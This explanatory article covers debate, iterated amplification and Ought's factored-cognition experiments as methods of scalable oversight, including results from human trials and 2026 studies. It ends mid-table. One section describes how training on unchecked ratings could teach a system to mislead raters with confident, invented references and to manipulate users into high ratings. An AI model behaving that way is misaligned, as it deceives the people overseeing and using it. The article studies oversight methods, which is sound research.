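# Debate and question decomposition as ways to supervise AI: the work of OpenAI and Ought

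## The problem of training on answers nobody can check

Debate and question decomposition are two methods for supervising an AI system on tasks that the supervisor, whether a person or a weaker model, cannot do or check unaided. Researchers now call this scalable oversight. In decomposition, people or models split a hard question into easier subquestions and combine the answers. In debate, two models argue for competing answers and a weaker judge, usually a person, picks the winner. Researchers at OpenAI published training schemes based on each idea in 2018. At the same time, Ought, a non-profit research organisation, was studying whether people can solve hard problems in small pieces.

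### Where a training signal comes from

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs do better by some measure. The labels, demonstrations or rewards that supply this measure are called the training signal. In supervised learning, the signal is a set of examples paired with the right outputs, such as photographs labelled with the names of the objects in them, and the model learns to give those outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model tries things out, receives a number called a reward for how well it did, and gradually does more of what earned high rewards.

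A language model learns to predict the next fragment of text by training on a very large body of writing, so it can also follow a question with an answer. Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training that fits the model to a particular job. Language models play a small part in the 2018 papers because they were still weak, so the first experiments used images and algorithmic puzzles.

Textbook machine learning assumes that a training signal is available. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account by Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, points out that in practice the signal has to come from somewhere. Sometimes a program can produce it, by counting the score in a game of Go or checking that a list of numbers is in order. More often people produce it, either by performing the task for the model to imitate or by judging the model's attempts.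 Learning from human preferences uses the second method. People rate or compare outputs, a separate model learns to predict their judgments, and the system then trains by reinforcement learning to score well on those predictions. This technique is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and TIME describes Christiano as one of its principal architects.

### Tasks people can demonstrate, tasks they can judge, and the rest

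How much help a person can give depends on the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how hard they are to supervise. The easiest are tasks a person can demonstrate, such as classifying an image or picking up a block with a robotic gripper. The second level is tasks a person cannot perform but can judge. The paper's example is a simulated robot doing a backflip. Hardly anyone could work out the joint movements, but anyone can see whether the result looks like a backflip. The paper compares these two levels to the complexity classes P and NP, which are roughly the problems whose answers are easy to compute and those whose answers are easy to check. The third level is tasks a person cannot even judge without help, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice.

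*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) divides training signals slightly differently. It groups demonstration and judgment together as a "human" signal, calls a signal that a program can supply "algorithmic", and calls everything else "beyond human scale". Combining these three categories with the two kinds of learning gives six cases, and the paper offers an example of each.

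| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

In 2018 most machine learning fell into two of these cells, supervised learning from human labels and reinforcement learning with a scripted reward. Reinforcement learning from a human signal was just starting. Christiano and colleagues knew of no general method for the right-hand column. Their other examples of such tasks are setting economic policy, advancing the frontier of science and running the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do these tasks, or follow enough of what is happening to tell whether a system is doing them well. Waiting for results may be possible, for instance by measuring economic growth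 some years after a policy change, but a system that gets feedback only once every few years learns very slowly.

"Beyond human scale" here means beyond what one person can do alone. Many people working together, or one person with capable assistants, might be able to do more, and both of the 2018 proposals depend on that possibility.

### How rewarding plausible answers can train a system to mislead

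An example from Christiano and colleagues shows the trouble with simply letting people judge as best they can. Someone has a hundred-page design document and asks, "What are the largest risks when implementing this design?" Christiano and colleagues use the example to make a different point, about questions that come with more material than one person can read.

Suppose the largest risk comes from an assumption on page 12 that a table on page 80 contradicts. The person rating the model's answers has half an hour and has read the summary. One answer, technical and somewhat awkward, reports the contradiction. The rater would have to read both passages and much of what lies between them to confirm it. Another answer warns of cost overruns, staff shortages and late suppliers, in confident prose with a page number after each point. The rater prefers the second answer, so it gets the reward.

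One bad rating does little harm, but training repeats the step many thousands of times and strengthens whatever the high-scoring answers have in common. When the rater has not read the document, the ratings can't distinguish a correct answer from one that only looks correct. Mentioning familiar risks raises the score, and so does a confident tone. A page reference that the rater never checks gets the same reward whether or not the page supports the claim, so training does not discourage invented references, which are easier to produce than real ones. Although nobody designed the system to deceive, it learns to produce answers that look good because the rater could only judge how they looked. A more capable system would probably be better at this, so the problem may not shrink as models improve.

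Christiano and colleagues argue that when developers can't get an accurate training signal, they fall back on a proxy, a measure that is available now and usually goes together with what they want. Under hard optimisation, the proxy stops tracking what they want. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In their example, user satisfaction is the proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system trained to maximise it, they write, might "maintain fraudulent appearances or effectively manipulate users into providing high ratings". They could cite earlier cases in which systems had exploited a badly chosen objective, but their own experiments did not test the prediction, because they used small puzzles with known answers and no human raters.

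Eight years later, at least one of the three is more worried. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that developers now train AI agents by reinforcement learning to get as much reward as they can, and that public evidence from recent incidents suggests the danger is more than theoretical. He does not name the incidents. Because he is writing about agents, which choose sequences of actions in the world, his remark applies more to the pursuit of reward in general than to the narrower case of a rater who cannot check an answer.

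Christiano and colleagues give safety and usefulness as their two reasons for wanting a training signal on such tasks. A signal would be useful because supervised and reinforcement learning are powerful wherever one exists, so a way to produce one for transit planning or economic policy would let models learn work they currently can't.

### Why both groups chose question answering

To study the problem, researchers needed a task. The choice is easy for Go, where the task is to choose moves, the data are recorded games and the objective is to win. Presenting Ought's work in a talk in spring 2018, Andreas Stuhlmüller pointed out that none of these choices is obvious for deliberation, his term for thinking something through. Ought chose question answering because nearly every other task can be posed as a question, provided that the question may refer to outside data.

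Some tasks involve material too long to include in a question or answer. "Why did the protagonist crash the car in book X?" is a short question, but answering it requires the book, which is too long to paste in. An inspiring essay about architecture is too long to return as a short reply. Both requests can be handled if questions and answers can contain references to larger objects, which a worker opens only where needed. Irving and colleagues use a similar arrangement for debate. Their examples are a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky, with the question whether it supports the theory of cosmic inflation, and a hundred-page summary of the effects of quantitative easing. In either case the debaters show the judge small parts as the argument requires. The transit system can also be posed as a question this way, by asking what network the city should build given its maps and passenger counts.

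Christiano and colleagues had another reason. In their method, the model being trained also assists the person, so it must be able to handle whatever the person asks. The parts of a question are themselves questions, so a model that answers questions in general can help with all of them.

The reduction is weakest for tasks that involve taking actions. A robot must see the result of its first movement before choosing its second, so Irving and colleagues proposed holding a separate debate for each action. Stuhlmüller said that Ought knew in the abstract how to approach a system that interacts with a changing world and wanted to try it in practice, but neither group had yet done so.

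### The two proposals

Decomposition rests on two assumptions about people, which OpenAI illustrates with the network-security example. The first is that a person who cannot defend a large network can still break the job into parts, such as considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The second is that a person can do the smallest parts directly, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. If both assumptions hold, small answers that people can vouch for add up to a large answer that no one could have given or checked whole, and a model can learn from it. In OpenAI's version, iterated amplification, the model answers the subquestions itself as it improves. Under the name factored cognition, Ought studied the underlying question of whether hard thinking can be done in small pieces by workers who each see only a little of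 the problem. With the design document, one worker might list the assumptions in a single chapter while another compares one of them with one table, and nobody reads all hundred pages.

Debate leaves the question whole and has a second model argue against the first. One model answers that the largest risk is a shortage of staff. The other replies that page 12 contradicts page 80 and shows the judge the two passages, so the judge has only two pages to read. Each model gains only when the other loses, which gives it a reason to expose what the other leaves out. Irving and colleagues hypothesized that the judge could settle the final point in dispute without understanding everything that led to it. They wrote that debate would need extensive testing with real people and real models before anyone could trust it.

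Amplification and debate are closely related, and the OpenAI papers on them share two of their three authors. In both, AI systems help a person work through the subquestions that matter. Christiano and colleagues say the main difference is who answers those subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers them, while in debate, the answers come from one of the debaters, who already has an answer to defend.

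### The people, and what became of the two groups

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei wrote the debate paper at OpenAI. The amplification paper, by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei, followed in October 2018. At Ought, Stuhlmüller worked on factored cognition with Ozzie Gooen, Ben Rachbach, Andrew Schreiber and Ben Weinstein-Raun. Christiano sat on Ought's board with Owain Evans, another AI researcher, which explains much of the vocabulary the two groups share. Stuhlmüller described Ought's process of answering questions through trees of subquestions as essentially identical to what Christiano called amplification.

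Ought later turned to building a product, Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find papers and extract information from them. In September 2023 Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to the new company and that most of its staff had moved there. An independent board, by then Evans, Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, made the decision because it believed Elicit could raise money and grow in a way that Ought could not. Ought kept a stake in the company. The board expected Ought to do very little for the next few years, though Ought might resume work if Elicit returned a profit. Elicit reported raising $9 million in its first funding round and described its mission, like Ought's, as scaling up good reasoning with machine learning. The current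 product page, Elicit's *AI for research & decision-making*, lists literature search, research reports and systematic reviews.

The OpenAI authors later went their separate ways. OpenAI (2020) announced in December that Amodei was leaving with a handful of colleagues to start a new project, which became Anthropic. According to NDTV, he co-founded it to follow his own principles for developing AI. Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security.

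Irving has stayed closest to the original subject. In *Why I joined AISI*, he recalls leading the Reflection Team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. In April 2024 he joined the UK government's AI safety institute, now the AI Security Institute, where he became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he explains that he is leaving for family reasons and will start a non-profit for alignment research. The non-profit, Resolution, launched in 2026 under the name Sequent, and its many interests include the theory and testing of amplification and debate. Its founders write that they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed by itself.

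## Breaking a question into small pieces, and what happened when people tried

Researchers can test decomposition before they have a capable model, because people can do every part of the work. In 2018, Ought set out to do this to learn whether factored cognition, or thinking done in small pieces, is possible. Ought later noted that a positive answer would not by itself make any AI system safe. Developers would still need a way to train a model on the results, and the same technique could be just as useful for delegating work to other people.

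### One question, one worker, fifteen minutes

The basic unit of the design is the workspace, a page that holds one question. In Ought's description, the worker who opens it can reply, write notes on a scratchpad or ask a subquestion. Each subquestion opens a new workspace for a different worker, who sees the subquestion but not the question it came from. When that worker replies, the answer appears in the first workspace. The second worker can ask subquestions too, so one question can lead to a tree of subquestions.

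Each worker spends only a short time on a problem. Stuhlmüller usually gave the limit as fifteen minutes, and it has the same purpose as the isolation. Someone who spends a week on a problem builds up hunches and half-remembered facts that appear in no record. If every worker leaves after fifteen minutes, only what somebody wrote down passes to the next step, and another person can inspect it and a model can learn from it. Ought expected these rules to change how people think, and wanted a way of reasoning that they would endorse rather than a copy of their ordinary thinking.

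The top workspace starts with a fixed budget, which keeps the tree from growing without end. Its worker divides the budget among the subquestions, giving more to the ones that look hard.

Ought calls its references to large objects pointers, and a worker often doesn't need to open them. For example, a worker told to apply procedure #1 to every item in list #2 can split off the first item, ask one subquestion about it and another about the rest of the list, and then join the two answers. The worker can do this without learning what the procedure does or what the list contains.

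Stuhlmüller also described the scheme more formally, as two functions. The human policy takes a context, which is a fixed snapshot of a workspace, and returns an action. It has no memory, so the action depends only on the snapshot. The transition function takes a context and an action and returns a set of new contexts. When the action is a subquestion, it returns the old workspace with a reference to the subquestion added, and a fresh workspace with only the subquestion in it. Applying the two functions repeatedly grows the tree. The training data for a model would be pairs of contexts and actions.

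### A tree for counting the cells in a frog

In 2019, Ought collected questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, often called a Fermi estimate. One example is how many cells there are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a frog less than a centimetre long. Ought broke this question down by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of one of its cells. The table follows that breakdown with illustrative figures, and each row represents a separate worker.

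| Worker | Question the worker sees | What the worker does | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many cells are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis* frog? | Asks the three subquestions below, the last one after the first two replies arrive | 2.5 million to 50 million |
| 2 | What is the volume of an adult *Paedophryne amauensis* frog? | Treats the body as a box about 8 mm by 3 mm by 2 mm and allows for the corners | 20 to 50 cubic millimetres |
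| 3 | What is the volume of a cell in that frog? | Treats the cell as a cube 10 to 20 micrometres across | 1,000 to 8,000 cubic micrometres |
| 4 | What are the lowest and highest results of dividing 20–50 cubic millimetres by 1,000–8,000 cubic micrometres? | Converts the units, then divides the smallest volume by the largest and the largest by the smallest | 2.5 million to 50 million |

Worker 4 never learns that the question is about a frog. In his own example of a Fermi estimate, Stuhlmüller used upper and lower bounds, which carry the uncertainty in the parts through to the answer.

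Errors also carry through to the final answer. If worker 3 mistakenly gives the size of a bacterium, about one micrometre across, the final count will be at least a thousand times too high. Worker 1 may know nothing about cells and has little reason to notice. The remedy is to use more of the budget, for example by asking a second worker the same subquestion and comparing the replies.

### Running a program and finding one

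Arithmetic fits the scheme easily. A worker can break a long multiplication into smaller ones and add the results. A worker can also sum a list by adding the first number to a colleague's total for the rest. Such examples lead easily to the claim that the scheme can run any algorithm, since workers can follow the rules of a programming language and carry out any program written in it.

Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, demonstrated this in late 2018. He used the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation, and a question-answering system that stores each human action and reuses it whenever the same situation comes up. According to Ought, he answered the question "What does [expression] evaluate to?" by hand for two short expressions, and the system could then use the stored actions to evaluate every further expression without human help, including ones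 that loop forever.

This does not show that people can solve hard problems by decomposition. Elkins already knew the rules of the lambda calculus, so the system only had to carry them out. For most hard questions nobody has a procedure to follow, and finding one is the hard part. According to Ought, if the scheme can't solve some problem, it is because workers doing short tasks can't come up with the required program, not because the scheme can't run it.

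Worker 3 in the frog example already knows roughly how big a cell is, which hides a further difficulty. Stuhlmüller discussed a similar case, deciding whether two sentences contradict each other. A worker who reads the language can judge this directly, but if no worker knows it, they would need a general method, such as computing the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of all possible pairs of its phrases. He thought finding the right method would be much harder than judging the sentences. He later admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in his examples, because they break down particular questions, whereas a system meant to go far beyond its workers' abilities would need them to specify general ways of learning and of reasoning with new concepts.

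### Reading tests and programming puzzles, 2018

By July 2018, Ought had run only informal tests, in which one person broke down the whole question alone. It thought it should already have tried the method with several people, because even a small trial would show how much harder the work is when people are actually isolated from one another.

Ought held those trials at the end of the year, in seven one-hour online sessions. Each had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations, who together spent about fifty hours on the trials. They used Mosaic, a web application that shows each person one workspace at a time. In six of the sessions, participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. They had about 90 seconds per workspace in every session except the last.

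The participants solved only a few of the problems they attempted. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, which was longer than a session. The 90-second limit made the work frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for instance to 400 characters, rather than how long they had. The participants also lacked shared habits. For example, they hadn't settled whether someone with time left over should use it or give it back to the person who asked.

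To get through larger trees, Ought added participants it called oracles, who had the full text and no time limit. The oracles directly answered the subquestions that would teach Ought least about decomposition and left the more interesting ones to the isolated workers.

In the second experiment, the relay trials, participants worked in sequence instead of in a tree. Each spent ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems, and then left notes and code for a stranger to continue. Ninety-eight people signed up. They solved four of the 40 problems in 281 attempts, which took about 47 hours in total.

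Four out of forty is a better result than it sounds, because the average problem got only about seven turns, or seventy minutes, and fifteen got fewer than five turns. Ought also pointed out that some participants couldn't have solved these puzzles alone even with unlimited time, and that participants, who were strangers to each other, sometimes passed on bugs. A later account, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, concludes that groups could solve some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. The organiser could not tell how much of this was due to the choice of problems, the make-up of the groups or the software.

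One participant in the same account recalled that on some turns he opened a ten-page document listing everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases he spent his whole ten minutes reading. He made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained job. One puzzle needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and he could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. So the relay worked when somebody had already found a good piece to split off, but finding one took an understanding of the whole problem, which was hard to get within the time limit.

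Ought described all of these trials as exploratory, meant to improve its methods rather than settle the question. Stuhlmüller tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". He was confident that the same people could learn to answer the SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but doubted that the sessions had reached the hardest part of the problem.

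### From producing answers to checking them

Until March 2019, Ought had participants divide a task, such as listing all the nouns in a sentence, into pieces and do the pieces themselves. It then switched to what it calls factored evaluation, in which someone else supplies the answers and participants divide up the work of judging them. In the noun example, they would decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer.

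Ought had several reasons for the change. Where experts or trained models can already produce good answers, there is little point in rebuilding their ability out of fifteen-minute tasks. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. The trees for producing answers had turned out to be enormous. Finally, comparisons between answers are useful for training, because a model that can't copy a demonstration exactly also needs feedback on which of its imperfect attempts is better.

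The new experiments deliberately gave two experts more information than the judge. The judge had to decide what a Pitchfork reviewer thought of an album. Both experts had read the review, but the judge could read at most 650 characters in total, which wasn't enough to finish it. One expert gave an honest answer, while the other tried to make a wrong one sound plausible. The judge could ask up to six follow-up questions before choosing between them. Neither expert could misquote the review or lie about where a quotation came from, so the judge could rely on the quoted text but not on anything else the experts said.

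Each follow-up question also received two competing answers, one honest and one malicious, and a new judge had to choose between them. The process ended only when a judge decided without asking another question. One extreme case lasted more than two months, and its 22 participants worked through 195 assignments and 42 subquestions without reaching a verdict on the original question. Ought responded with a version in which the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest of the tree to each other.

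Ought had also hoped that good strategies would emerge once enough people were trying to win. Some tactics appeared, but most were too specific to the rules of this game and to music reviews. Ought decided to have its own staff design strategies and test them one layer at a time. It also planned to give the same subtask to several people and combine their votes, because even skilled participants made avoidable mistakes. Ought said it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably.

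### The Roger Ebert test

In January 2020, Ought published a smaller and more controlled test that used reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. For each review, an expert read the whole text and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a case for the claim, whether or not it was true. A second expert who had also read the review added quotes meant to rebut the case.

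Ought called the result a claim tree and made each one in three versions. At depth 0 a judge saw only the claim. At depth 1 the judge also saw quotations supporting it and the rebuttals. At depth 2 the claim rested on subclaims, and each subclaim on quotations. Different judges handled the different steps, and none of them read the review. One might estimate how likely a subclaim was to be true from its quotations, while another assumed all the subclaims were true and estimated how likely that made the main claim.

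At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates by taking a percentile and comparing it with a threshold. It often chose a low percentile so that a few doubters could make a step fail. For example, if the estimates were 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, the 25th percentile would be 17.5 percent. A tree passed only if every step passed, on the principle that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step.

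At depth 0, the judges saw only the claims and could not tell which were true. Their median estimate was 50 percent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of 51 correctly. They did better with evidence. Ought then looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims at each depth while keeping at least 80 percent of acceptances correct.

| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
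|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 (claim only) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Depth 1 (quotations) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Depth 2 (subclaims and quotations) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

At depth 2 the method accepted only one false claim, but it rejected more than half of the true ones. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51 percent. Ought had picked the settings after seeing the data, so the figures overstate the method's performance. The settings mattered a great deal. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. Ought said that the results did not show whether depth 2 was better than depth 1. This is a serious gap, because the whole proposal depends on deeper trees doing better than shallow ones.

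The judges disagreed widely about the same step given the same evidence. They also tended to believe what they read, on average rating most steps as more likely true than not, even when the underlying claim was false. Their estimates still helped distinguish false claims from true ones. Nine of the trees for false claims had at least one step with a combined estimate below 25 percent, compared with only one tree for a true claim.

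The judges' mistakes are the most informative part of the results. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations included the words "kids" and "brats" for the characters. Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered and the rebuttal could contain only 200 characters of direct quotation. Another false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned his interest in the film's politics and his excitement that it was spreading. They did not show that he was excited because of the politics, and his actual reason was the film's artistic approach to history. Judges did not notice this gap in the argument, and no quotation from the review could have pointed it out.

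Eight of the nine false claims that got through had this kind of missing evidence. True claims often failed for a related reason. If a critic spends two paragraphs conveying that a film is avant-garde but never says so, for example, no short extract shows this.

Ought listed other weaknesses: its own employees wrote the claims and the trees, they chose claims that a small tree could support, and some participants judged several steps of the same tree. Ought concluded that the method could separate some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle even for arguments with one to five steps. It proposed letting rebuttals include claims of their own and building larger trees.

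### Whether hard problems come apart

Many of the errors in the Ebert test happened in steps that still depended on something outside them. These errors illustrate the main objection to factored cognition, which is that hard problems may not divide into pieces that make sense on their own.

Stuhlmüller had raised a strong version of it himself. A student who reaches an exercise in the middle of a mathematics textbook has already solved many easier ones and built up concepts and a feel for what to try. A crowd of people who each have fifteen minutes and have not read the book would have to replace that gradual learning with something explicit, perhaps by recording the meaning of each relevant statement in enough detail that a later worker could check whether one implies another. Ought was not sure how to do this. Stuhlmüller acknowledged the resemblance to "good old-fashioned AI", the earlier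 attempt to build intelligence from hand-written symbols and rules. He thought Ought had the advantage that it could allow computations far too large to run, because it planned to have a model imitate their results.

The hundred-page design document shows how quickly the work grows. An engineer who has read it all notices that page 12 contradicts page 80. Workers who have each read one page can't notice this, so someone has to show both passages to the same worker. Suppose the document contains 200 assumptions and 40 tables. Checking every assumption against every table takes 8,000 comparisons, or 2,000 hours at fifteen minutes each. Finding a flaw that only shows when three passages are read together takes far more comparisons. A good worker would guess which comparisons matter and skip the rest, but that guess depends on knowing the whole document.

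Large organisations raise the same worry, since they also divide problems among people and are not known for getting more insightful as they grow. The comparison is not quite fair, because employees have careers and departments to protect, whereas every worker in a tree could be a copy of one model with one aim, and all the copies could use a procedure once it had been worked out. But organisations also fail because people lack information. Someone answering a narrow question often doesn't know which detail would change the decision above, however much he wants to help. In a very large tree, workers also have a great many replies to choose from, and they will tend to pass upward the most convincing ones, which are not always the most accurate.

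A thought experiment extends the objection from ability to safety. Workers arrive knowing only arithmetic, can pick up algebra in a day, and then leave for good. Together they must design a machine that depends on advanced calculus. If no worker ever understands calculus, either the project fails or they carry out a procedure that none of them understands, like clerks running a computer program by hand. In the second case the machine might work, but the workers' good intentions no longer protect anyone, because no worker could tell a harmful design from a harmless one. Decomposition was supposed to give people steps they could vouch for, but that helps little when the harm appears only once the steps are combined.

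### Replies to the objection

Defenders of decomposition can accept that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. They need only the narrower claim that workers can combine their efforts without starting a harmful process none of them intended. Whether that is possible for a given task depends on how far the task can be divided into smaller pieces, which should be tested rather than settled by intuition.

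Their most common reply is that the method is meant for a much larger scale. If every worker asks two subquestions, a tree 100 levels deep has about 10³⁰ workspaces. That is too many to run, so the plan was to train a model to give the answers the tree would have given, adding one level at a time. At that size, 8,000 comparisons are negligible, and exhaustive methods that would be impractical for ten volunteers become reasonable. Storing and reusing answers also helps, but Ought noted that it would not be enough. The number of steps doubles with every level, so automating even 90 percent of them leaves far too many, and a model has to replace whole branches.

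This reply makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If only astronomically large trees count, no experiment with people can provide evidence against the hypothesis, and successes with small trees provide little evidence for it. The reply also assumes that training captures the answers the tree would have produced, which other experiments test separately.

A second reply is that workers can reason about how to decompose a question. In Ought's version, the first subquestion is "What approach should we take to problem #1?" The answer comes back as a pointer, #2, and the next subquestion is what results from applying approach #2 to problem #1. If the first subquestion gets a larger budget, the approach can change completely. Workers can also ask how to look for approaches. For the textbook exercise, they might spend most of their effort working out how people with fifteen minutes each should study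 a chapter.

Stuhlmüller considered this the most important kind of reasoning for the scheme, but the evidence for it is thin. In the music-review experiments, Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, suggested that the judge always begin by asking the experts for a procedure for deciding between the answers, and then carry it out. Ought thought that this and the participants' other proposed strategies contained promising ideas, but that none was sufficient by itself. Asking for a method shifts the difficulty to a new question, which the workers may or may not be better at answering.

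A further reply is that the trials are weak evidence that decomposition can't work. They had few participants and rules that kept changing, and hardly anyone had time to become skilled. Ought had also planned to use problems that were especially likely to defeat decomposition, such as puzzles that people solve only after sleeping on them, and failure on those would leave open whether it works on milder tasks. The trials are better evidence of how slow decomposition is, since a group needed at least six times as long as one person on a reading question and often much longer. Participants also handled clearly defined pieces well, but did badly when they had to judge what was missing from a piece.

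### Dividing work between people and models in 2026

In recent experiments, a language model does most of the work, including the decomposition, and hands people only the parts it is unsure of. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and members of the public recruited online. The model broke each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People answered the subtasks where its confidence was below 80 percent, and the model then assembled a final answer. The test used 191 questions on which the model had been least confident.

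The effect depended on the kind of task. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages, by 18 on very hard academic questions and by 10 on factual questions requiring web searches. Xu and colleagues attribute these gains to the tasks splitting into independent parts. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 41.7 points. These subsets are small, with probably only a dozen or so science questions, so a few answers can change the percentages a lot. Human help with the subtasks also explains little of the largest gain, since people received only 0.5 percent of the subtasks for the long passages, compared with nearly half for the factual questions.

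On three sets of questions about detecting deception, breaking up the task made no difference. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI system might be acting suspiciously, the model produced subtasks about gardening. None of them was about whether the system was deceiving anyone, so the people answering them never considered that possibility. The film reviews had a similar problem, since each piece could be sound even though none of them contained what mattered.

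Shi, Christ and colleagues tried to fix this in a larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). Their model, from Google's Gemini family, states the overall objective, explains how each subtask relates to it, and can break unresolved parts down further. This gives up some of the isolation that Ought insisted on, but a person who knows the purpose of a subtask can more easily notice what the list of subtasks leaves out.

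Across 3,957 questions related to AI safety, people were right 62.5 percent of the time alone and 64.5 percent with this help. But on questions that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, the help was associated with a drop in people's accuracy from 36.2 to 21.8 percent, while on those it got right their accuracy rose by 11.5 points. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not prove that the assistance caused these changes. One likely reason is that Gemini left people little to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, it filled in answers to 96 percent of the subtasks, and in 86.5 percent of sessions it left none open, so participants mostly reviewed its answers instead of working out their own.

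## Training a model on answers built from subanswers

Iterated amplification is meant to teach a model the answers that a very large tree of subquestions would produce, without anyone working through the whole tree. A person splits a question once, and the model being trained answers the parts. The model then trains on the combined answer until it can give that answer unaided. It can then answer that question when it comes up as part of a harder one. Consulting the model on the parts is amplification, and training it to answer directly is distillation, so researchers also call the method iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA.

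### The algorithm

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X. They write Amplifyᴴ(X) for H working with several copies of X. Given a question Q, H asks a subquestion Q₁ and X returns an answer A₁, which H can use to choose the next subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes the final answer, A. X then learns from Amplifyᴴ(X) the way an ordinary model learns from a person's labels.

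To compare two designs for a city's transit system, for example, H might ask which one is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. H then has to weigh the answers using both facts and value judgments, such as how much risk to accept. No outside measure defines a good answer. The goal is implicit in how H asks questions and combines the answers, and Christiano and colleagues want X to learn the goal and the skill at the same time.

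A person can't do this for millions of training questions, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate H. It only has to choose subquestions and combine replies, which should take much less data than learning to answer whole questions. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers sampled questions with help from X, and the software records every subquestion, reply and final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict what H will ask and conclude.
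3. H′ takes over H's role and answers many more questions with help from X.
4. X trains by supervised learning on the questions and final answers from step 3, without seeing the subquestions.

The first two processes have to continue throughout training because X's replies change as it improves. H will respond differently to a sensible reply than to a useless one, so old records no longer reliably show how H would respond.

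At the start, X answers at random and H gets nothing from consulting it. H can still answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. Once X answers easy questions sensibly, H can use its answers to work out slightly harder ones, and X learns those too. At every stage, H working with copies of X does a little better than X alone. The combination does not have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies of X do only 10 percent better than one copy, their answers are still worth training on. But progress stops if X loses as much in imitating the combination as H added by coordinating the copies.

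### Why only one level is ever expanded

Suppose a question takes six levels of decomposition, and each question splits into two subquestions. The full tree has 126 subquestions, 64 of them at the bottom. In iterated amplification, H′ generates only the top two, and X answers each of them in a single step because earlier training covered questions of that size. A six-level question therefore takes no more work than a one-level question. In the 2018 experiments, producing one training answer took three to ten calls to each of the two models.

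This works only if X is trained on both the questions that developers care about and every kind of subquestion that H might ask. For real tasks, developers would start with the questions they care about and have to work out which subquestions to add.

Once training ends, developers keep X and discard the decomposition. X answers in one step and may reach its answers in a completely different way from H. Christiano and colleagues consider this important because solving a problem in pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. A model that has seen many transit plans might recognise a bad one at once, as an experienced planner would.

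The finished model, however, no longer produces the written steps that people could inspect. Its answers match the combination's answers on the training questions but may differ on others. In a discussion of Christiano's essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, one commenter said the hardest challenge of the approach was making the distillation step safe. The commenter also doubted that a training method restricted enough to trust could keep up with unrestricted ones, and guessed that this approach had only a 10 percent chance of producing an aligned general system in less than five times the usual development time. Christiano was more hopeful. In 2017 he had put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train harmless, state-of-the-art agents at "perhaps as high as 50%", though neither estimate was based on an experiment.

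### Learning to multiply 384 by 19

*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) illustrates the process with multiplication. A single model, M, both answers questions and splits them up. M can already add. Its first training examples are the base cases, which are products of single digits, such as 9 × 8 = 72, and multiplications by ten, such as 10 × 234 = 2,340. It is also given demonstrations of how to split a harder product, such as 8 × 17 = 8 × 10 + 8 × 7.

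The example splits 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and then splits those again. The table gives one order in which M could learn the pieces. In each row, M can already give the products in the third column in a single step.

| Round | New product | What M combines | Answer M trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 19 | 4 × 10 = 40 and 4 × 9 = 36 | 76 |
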